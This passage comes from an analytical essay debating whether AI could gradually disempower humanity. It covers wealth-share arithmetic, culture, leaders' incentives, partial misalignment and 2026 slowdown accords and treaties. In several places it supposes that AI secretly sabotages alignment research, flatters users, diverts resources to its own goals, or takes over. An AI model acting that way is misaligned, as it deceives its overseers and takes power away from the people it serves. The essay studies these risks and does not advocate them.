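| 25 | 8% | 11 times | 1% |
| 53 | 50% | 156 times | 1% |
| 75 | 87% | About 1,300 times | 1% |
| 100 | 98% | About 13,800 times | 1% |

People become far richer while losing nearly all of their relative position, which is what Millidge expects during the transition. With the tax, AI wealth also grows by 10 percent a year and never catches up. (If the government gave the revenue to people, the AI share would fall slightly.)

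If AI systems started with a share of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, they would need only 26 more years to catch up, or 79 instead of 53. But they would never catch up if they started with nothing and could never acquire anything, and Davidson sees no reason why competition would make people give them property. A person can compete by telling an AI to earn as much money as possible without supervision, and still own the proceeds.

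The difference between the growth rates matters more. If people's own AI systems invested as well as independent ones, human wealth would grow just as fast, unless people spent much more of it. So a permanent difference would need a cause, such as unfaithful advisers, laws that keep people out of the best investments, or a lasting cost of supervising AI.

The tax also has to work for as long as the difference lasts. If the government collected only half of the tax, AI wealth would grow by 15 percent a year and catch up after 103 years. By then the government might depend on the companies it was supposed to tax.

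Ownership may not bring much control either. Shareholders already know less about a company than its managers do, and Millidge expects this gap to widen when AI systems run businesses that no human investor understands. People might lose practical control long before they stop owning most of the wealth. But the 99 percent could also belong to a few hundred families who control it effectively. The table's figures would be the same in both cases.

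### Can people with money still shape culture?

Davidson thinks that if people remain much richer than AI systems, they will probably keep control of culture too. AI may produce most films, news and conversation, but people will decide what to pay for. Some will become addicted to things that harm them. He expects these people to visibly lose status and influence, while others, including later generations, copy those who are doing well.

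Kulveit objected that this treats people's preferences as if they came from outside culture, when culture does much to create them. A company that produces most of what someone reads can change what that person wants to read next. As an example, he said that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money had influenced right-wing American discussion on Twitter and even what Elon Musk thinks.

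Davidson found this interesting but noted that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. The participant replying for Kulveit pointed out that people already produce clickbait for money. A clickbait company's shareholders could get richer while its readers' judgement got worse, even if the company's AI was perfectly obedient.

Another commenter, citing Voltaire, argued that cheap AI could make culture more balanced. The French court read him although he attacked its privileges, perhaps because no equally witty writer defended them. AI could end that shortage of witty writing. If groups that wanted people to stay in charge paid for only 1 percent of AI-generated material, they might still make it as engaging as the other 99 percent, and people might prefer it. The argument assumes that audiences would find this material and that spending more would soon stop making content more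 persuasive.

These arguments leave it uncertain how culture would change. Davidson doesn't claim that human spending guarantees a good result, and he agrees with Kulveit and his co-authors that harmful ideologies could spread more easily once a society no longer needs healthy, productive people to survive.

### Why wouldn't the people in charge stop it?

Davidson thinks the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies, perhaps dozens of people, would be especially hard to disempower. He thinks they would have truthful AI advisers and strong selfish reasons to keep control. They would also face one another in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each could gain by cheating once, but the others could cheat back later, so lasting cooperation may be in everyone's interest. Even if cooperation failed, a leader might wait in a bunker while AI delegates competed, and later take control of whatever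 the delegates had won.

Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how states and large companies work, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. He had already argued in *Shell Games and Flinches* that powerful AI would mostly pursue institutions' aims. In his reply to Davidson, he asked whose instructions a government's AI would follow. If it served the institution, officials might approve its decisions without having any real power. If it served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, a change Kulveit expects the state and its citizens to resist.

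His example of power that exists only in name is the British king's power over the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs for kings who could decide what to charge and how to spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Duvenaud similarly compared the human owners of a machine economy to a "useless head of state" in his interview with Wiblin.

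A commenter answered that British kings didn't lose their power so quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later kings had seen Louis XVI executed in France. A closer parallel would be AI systems taking some countries by force and the others surrendering peacefully. This seriously weakens the comparison, because it makes the British example look more like a takeover.

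Davidson also asked why officials wouldn't notice what was happening and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's distinction identifies a way for humans to lose control without disobedient AI, but it doesn't show that officials would be unable to regain control.

One co-author suggested that leaders might not want to cooperate. A leader could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterward, with no limits on what it does. If many leaders did this, others might have to follow or lose their positions sooner. Leaders who preferred to cooperate would still have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and there may be no obviously fair way to do that.

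Davidson thought the bargain must involve misalignment, because otherwise a leader could hand power to an AI that represented the leader's interests. The co-author disagreed, arguing that people can face hard choices between short-term and long-term goals even if AI does exactly what they ask. They may both be right about different cases, since whether the leader faces such a choice depends on how much the leader must give up to keep an AI faithful.

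Suppose two equal firms grow by 10 percent a year, and one makes a one-time investment of 5 percent of its resources to ensure that its AI will always serve its owners. It stays 5 percent smaller than its rival, which may be bearable. If keeping control of its AI instead reduces its growth to 8 percent a year, it will be 40 percent of its rival's size after 50 years. Competition could then force people to give up control even though a technical solution existed.

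Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. An owner who hires an excellent manager makes fewer decisions but may get more of what she wants. Davidson thinks refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. If he is right, counting the decisions people still make would be misleading.

### Could AI stay slightly misaligned for decades?

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive if AI isn't seeking power but never serves people quite as it should. If AI is badly misaligned, the danger becomes a takeover, and he thinks the argument fails if AI is very well aligned. The distinctive version therefore requires AI to stay between these extremes while people slowly lose their influence.

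He doubts that it would. People could have millions of superhuman AI systems work on alignment for three years, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human. If the systems were aligned well enough to make some progress, they could build better successors to make more. If they made no progress, one likely explanation is that they were secretly sabotaging the work, which is the familiar danger of power-seeking AI.

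A hypothetical rule shows how the middle ground between aligned and misaligned AI could be unstable. Suppose that when a fraction e of an AI system's decisions go against what people want, the fraction for its successor is 5e². A system at exactly 20 percent produces an equally flawed successor, but any small departure from 20 percent grows with each generation. A system that starts at 15 percent leads to successors at 11, 6 and then 2 percent, while one that starts at 25 percent leads to successors at 31 and then 49 percent.

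But a moderate level of flaws can last if something keeps adding new ones. Suppose competition leads developers to cut corners, which adds 4 percentage points in every generation. The rule becomes 5e² + 0.04, and systems that start at 10 percent improve only until they reach about 5.5 percent. Systems that start at 15 percent, which recovered under the old rule, now get worse.

Davidson gives several reasons the problem might persist. Alignment might become harder as AI gets more intelligent and takes on more complex work, or companies might have to keep sacrificing performance to align their AI. AI systems might also care only about being rewarded for each task, so they would neither sabotage alignment research nor try very hard to help with it. He thinks people would probably notice this, but might accidentally create power-seeking AI while trying to correct it.

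The co-author who raised the hundred-year bargain expects the sacrifices in performance to be large. If they are, companies might refuse to use a solution to alignment even if researchers had one. Nobody knows how large the sacrifices will be, so Davidson's argument is a good reason to doubt a lasting middle but doesn't rule one out.

The participants also use "alignment" differently. Kulveit thinks convincing versions of the thesis remain even if AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well, but he accepts that they wouldn't if "aligned" meant doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson disagrees with him about the first, more modest definition, which is closer to how we use the word here.

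### Davidson's best case for the other side

Davidson then tried to construct the strongest version of the thesis himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. In this scenario, using AI that is somewhat misaligned, but not power-seeking, brings a large competitive advantage.

People develop beliefs that justify using AI that spends some resources on its own goals. They decide that it is entitled to do so, even if the goal is making paperclips, or that it would be good for AI to succeed humanity. Others stop caring about what happens in 20 years. Customers prefer AI that plays down the danger, and companies gradually stop offering AI that is candid about awkward subjects. The minority who see what is happening are less willing to start AI companies, and those who do tend to adopt the beliefs that make their work seem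 respectable. Eventually people have to use AI that diverts over 99 percent of the value it produces to its own purposes.

The leaders in this story number in the hundreds and don't expect to die, so they have less reason to resist than the few dozen Davidson considered earlier. They also struggle to verify agreements. To check that a foreign AI will keep a promise, one country's AI must inspect the foreign AI's code and training data. The other country won't allow this because it can't verify that the inspecting AI will keep what it learns secret, and checking that would require the same kind of inspection.

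Davidson found this scenario coherent and interesting, but thought such a large cultural change unlikely, partly because culture often changes when older generations die, and people might now live much longer. He also expected power to be more concentrated than in the scenario, which would make agreement easier. One reply to the point about lifespans was that old people usually lose influence well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch with the institutions that shape culture.

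This version still involves misalignment, since the AI diverts value to its own purposes. So he tried a version in which alignment is solved. Developers know how to make truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer flattery and governments prefer AI that praises their motives. Companies don't want to admit this even to themselves, so their own leaders also lack honest advice, and no AI warns people as they approach a catastrophe.

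A few people might still obtain faithful AI and use it to protect their share of the world's wealth. But Davidson imagines them owning less than 1 percent, which might not be enough to secure most of what they value. For example, if humanity voted on how to use the resources of space, they would be outvoted.

He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely. AI has to be truthful when people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to questions where they can't. Employees of AI companies would also want honest systems for their own use. A co-author was less confident about advice, and asked why political leaders today so often appoint or listen to bad advisers.

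Davidson guessed, without a calculation, that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment was about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Mowshowitz, by contrast, considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if AI is aligned with its users and developers, provided that nothing more dramatic happens first. *Human empowerment in an AI society* also treats gradual disempowerment as one of the central ways advanced AI could go wrong.

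### What follows if it is only a lens?

If Davidson is right, gradual disempowerment has the status that Clarke and Whittlestone gave structural risk. We could ask how much the loss of human usefulness adds to the danger of a takeover or of power concentration, but it would make no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk gradual disempowerment accounts for. One commenter on his post suggested that even seriously misaligned AI might not be catastrophic if the economy still needed people. Another participant compared this to bad governments, most of which haven't starved or killed a large fraction of the citizens they depended on.

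The two ideas would then be useful for asking different questions. Someone investigating a possible coup could use both, asking what incentives the plotters had to act and whether they needed human soldiers.

However, a coherent case of complete disempowerment without misalignment or a seizure of power, even an unlikely one, would count against the view that the thesis is only a lens. Davidson's story in which nobody sells truthful AI seems to be such a case. The AI that is sold flatters people, as its makers and users intend, and nobody takes power by force. If AI that behaves as intended counts as aligned, gradual disempowerment can be a separate danger, although it may still be more useful as a lens if such cases are rare.

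Another reason Davidson gives gradual disempowerment less priority now is that people may be able to respond as the problem develops. Duvenaud still wants more work on it, but his forecast partly supports the lens view. He told Wiblin that in the future he considers most likely, people are gradually disempowered to some extent and then fail at alignment, or AI takes over much faster.

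## Would measures against racing also preserve human influence?

If the remedies for other structural risks would also prevent gradual disempowerment, a separate category for it has little practical use. Two different risks can share a remedy, just as washing hands helps prevent both influenza and food poisoning. But a government worried about both racing and lost influence would need to know whether ending the race was enough to preserve human influence. We can test each measure by supposing it succeeds completely and asking how much influence people would then have.

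### The remedies of 2019 and 2025

Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that legislatures, agencies and courts within a country can change companies' incentives through regulation and legal liability. They think the biggest obstacle is usually that regulators lack resources and expertise. States have no such authority above them, so they have to agree among themselves. Agreement requires a common definition of the problem, as well as the limits, monitoring and penalties described earlier.

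Their two historical examples met at least some of these conditions. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles, because each superpower might otherwise have built more missiles to get through the other's defences. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed outside it. Neither agreement gave people more influence over their own governments. Soviet citizens, for example, had no more say in 1973 than in 1971. But Soviet leaders still needed millions of workers and soldiers, whereas a similar treaty on AI might apply to governments that no longer needed so many people.

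Kulveit and his co-authors divide their proposals into four groups, one of which is measurement. Besides the economic and political metrics discussed earlier, they would track how much of popular culture people still create, how common close relationships with AI become, and how much AI takes part in lobbying. This tracking would do little to slow a race, though inspectors might use the same access to companies both to measure human influence and to help slow a race.

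Another group of proposals would limit AI's influence. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions or restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue could subsidise human work in important industries. These proposals overlap most with the 2019 remedies. Kulveit and his co-authors say that the proposals' success depends on international coordination, since a country that adopts them alone may fall behind. The monitoring and penalties that Zwetsloot and Dafoe want would therefore help. But a treaty against racing could differ greatly from one that protects human influence. It might cap the computing power that developers use to train new models, yet let firms replace clerks with existing models.

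The proposals for strengthening human influence have no close equivalent in the 2019 article. They include faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for each person's interests. A delegate could read a thousand-page bill overnight and tell a farmer which clause affects her. Delegates would help people keep up with competition but wouldn't end it, and the companies supplying them might compete even harder. Kulveit and his co-authors also warn that giving citizens more direct power could leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

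The last group of proposals in "Gradual Disempowerment", system-wide alignment, is mostly a research programme on how a whole society of people and AI systems could continue to serve people. By its own account, the paper lacks a compelling picture of success.

| If this succeeded completely | Effect on racing | Effect on human influence |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty capping the size of new AI systems | Ends the race for larger systems | People have longer to respond, but existing AI can still replace them |
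| Common safety rules with legal liability | Careless developers lose their advantage | Little change, because safe systems can replace people too |
| Worldwide limits on AI's property and authority | Developers and states gain less by winning | People keep more decisions and more wealth |
| A faithful AI delegate for every citizen | Little change, or more competition | People can follow and influence politics better |
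| Regular measurement of human influence | Little change | People notice losses sooner, but still have to act |

Only the measure in the third row clearly helps with both problems. The first gives people time, and its benefit depends on how they use it. Suppose, as in the earlier example of competition without biased advisers, that institutions hand over 3 percent of the remaining human decisions each year. After 30 years, people still make 40 percent of the decisions they started with. If a slowdown stops all handovers for two of those years, the figure is 43 percent. If people also use the two years to pass laws that cut the later rate to 1 percent, it is 75 percent. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the laws, although people might not have had time to pass them without the slowdown.

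### What the slowdown efforts of 2026 would change

Companies have had trouble committing to slow down alone. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that pausing would depend on its lead over competitors, which is the conditional restraint Zwetsloot and Dafoe would expect.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access to AI companies as employees have (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Training would continue,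 but Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

If the plan worked perfectly, developers would have less reason to cut corners, researchers would have more time to align AI, and governments would have more time to prepare for economic disruption, which Amodei lists among the risks. But the evaluators would check a company's safety practices, not whether its customers still needed people, so a company could pass every check and still sell a reliable system that replaced the entire staff of a tax office.

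The effect would also depend on what slowed down. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would delay the replacement of workers elsewhere but leave the most capable AI with a few companies, which could use it themselves.

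In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He agreed with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. His objection is about influence as much as safety, because if the heads of five companies decided together how quickly AI should improve, they might end the race without giving voters any say.

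Legislation would give voters more of a say. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for AI laws and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents his five main elements as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, a federal law that would override many state AI laws. Without such a law, state legislatures could pass stricter rules, which would leave more decisions with politicians whom voters can remove.

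Mowshowitz doubts the strategy behind the essay. Anthropic tries to raise the industry's standards by showing that a leading company can behave responsibly, but it has to race to lead, which encourages others to race too. He thinks this is a poor trade-off because the standards Anthropic aims for are still far too low.

The White House had meanwhile chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a one-page accord with the administration. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its layers of control, including monitoring models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and an internal team to make sure the monitoring works. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by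 the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the January date.

The accord meets some of the 2019 conditions. The companies have agreed on several dangers and on ways to monitor them, but the accord is voluntary, so nobody can enforce penalties. It also sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. If all six kept their promises, none could gain an advantage by skipping these checks.

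Complete success could speed up the loss of human influence, because firms and governments would hand more work to models they could trust. The accord gives citizens no new power over that choice, since the board committees belong to the companies. The administration has also created a Super Intelligence Force, named after its preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring say it will work with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, as well as AI companies, and produce a report within 120 days. Those groups may influence the report, but the government will decide what to do about it.

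### Talks between the United States and China

The wider agreement in Amodei's plan needs both the United States and China, but neither government welcomed his September essay. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, while a Chinese state newspaper described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei had given Chinese readers some reason to suspect this, because he argued that China must not overtake the United States during a slowdown and supported restricting its access to advanced chips. An agreement is hard to reach if one side thinks the limits are meant to preserve the other's lead.

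Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue that would meet by November. Shortly before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the governments had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Both measures might prevent accidents and misunderstandings, but they don't require either country to slow down.

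At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also urged caution about AI's negative aspects, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, though he considered the technology almost entirely positive.

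Bessent then said, more specifically, that the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). AsiaOne describes no way to check whether either country complies. Bessent also said that competition over AI would continue. The US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met.

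If both countries kept this agreement, their automated systems would be less likely to start a war within minutes. The agreement would therefore reduce strategic instability more than it would slow the race to build AI. It would also keep some people in charge of military force, which matters if the danger is that everyone loses influence. But the rule as Bessent described it would let a single commander approve an attack by thousands of autonomous weapons, without needing soldiers who could refuse the order. The rule also doesn't cover the police. Xi's phrase "human control" is similarly broad, because it fits control by one ruler as well as by citizens.

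A more ambitious agreement could remove much of the fear that makes governments automate to keep up with each other, but they would still have other reasons to automate, such as lower costs.

### A state strong enough to stop the race

Stopping a race could also make citizens less powerful. Suppose two rival states sign a treaty not to train larger AI systems. To enforce it, each registers advanced chips, licenses data centres and gives inspectors the power to search them. The treaty works perfectly, but existing AI systems can do most office work, and firms gradually adopt them.

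Before that happened, one of these governments collected 1,000 units of tax a year from 20 million workers. Now the workers pay 200 units, and AI companies operating in ten licensed data centres pay the other 800.

| | Before AI took over office work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tax lost if a million workers stop work for a year | 50 units | 10 units |
| Tax lost if one data centre closes for a year | None | 80 units |

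Closing one data centre would now cost the government as much as a strike by eight million workers. The companies in turn depend on the government, because it can withdraw their licences. If a trade union or newspaper wants to run its own AI system, the government can refuse and say that the treaty requires it to. Citizens may be unable to check that claim, because inspection reports contain military secrets. The other state has no reason to object, since its rival isn't building anything larger.

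In this case the treaty gave the government new powers just as the government stopped needing workers, though the treaty did not make workers less useful. Kulveit and his co-authors describe a similar danger when states protect people from harmful AI-driven changes in culture. A government that decides what AI may publish gains power over what citizens know about the government.

The severity of the conflict depends partly on what inspectors have to watch. The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with the ABM Treaty largely with their own satellites and other equipment, which gave neither government more power over its citizens. If dangerous AI requires enormous data centres, inspectors may only have to watch a few dozen buildings, but if developers learn to train it on ordinary office computers, enforcing the same limit could mean searching firms and homes.

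Governments can also build in protections. A legislature could set the limits, courts could hear appeals over refused licences, and the inspectors' powers could expire unless elected representatives renewed them. But these protections can make a treaty harder to reach. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson defends the 2025 thesis with a scenario in which democratic checks and balances are one reason leaders fail to coordinate. Two dictators might end a race more quickly than two presidents who need their legislatures' consent, but the dictators' citizens would have no say in the terms.

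### Should people wait until the problem is clearer?

Davidson thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. If an AI system or a group of people were about to seize power, it might be too late to respond once everyone could see it, and whoever was seizing power would resist. Gradual disempowerment would give people time to see it happening, and AI could help them find solutions unless it was severely misaligned. People would also have a very strong reason to cooperate if they were all about to lose everything.

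A government that acts early can end up solving the wrong problem. It might spend heavily on keeping human bank clerks and later discover that the real threat to its citizens was laws that only AI could understand. In a few years it might have much better evidence about which problem to solve.

Kulveit and his co-authors reply that the process may damage the means people normally use to correct mistakes, such as votes, strikes and protests. The harm may also be hard to recognise. If people get richer while they lose influence, they have the least reason to complain when complaining would do the most good. The strong incentive that Davidson expects may come only with absolute disempowerment, when people have little power left to act on it.

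Whether waiting is safe depends on how these speeds compare. Suppose institutions hand over 5 percent of the remaining human decisions each year, and people can reverse the process only while they still make at least half of all decisions. They have about 13 and a half years to reverse it. If the problem takes ten years to become clear and an international agreement takes another five, the agreement takes effect too late. If negotiations start after five years, on weaker evidence, people still make 60 percent of decisions when the agreement takes effect.

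At 3 percent a year, people would have almost 23 years before reaching the threshold, and waiting ten years would do much less harm. A measure that slowed the race could therefore make waiting safer if it also slowed the replacement of people. The real rate and threshold are unknown.

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave a different reason for starting early. They wanted people to begin work on norms and institutions while the world was relatively calm, because later they might have to argue about how to decide and what to decide at the same time. That had partly happened by September 2026. Amodei wrote that legislation could be too slow for the speed of AI progress and asked companies to set standards in the meantime, while critics such as Karpf questioned whether companies should have that role. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that a danger may grow faster than people can build institutions to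 deal with it, and Kulveit and his co-authors add that people may also become less able to build them.

Some measures can wait longer than others. Researchers need to start measuring human influence early, because they can't detect a decline without knowing the earlier level. Restrictions on AI systems owning property would probably be easier to pass before those systems, or the companies that run them, have a lot of money to spend on lobbying. Decisions about which jobs to reserve for people can wait for better evidence, as long as voters can still make their governments act on it.
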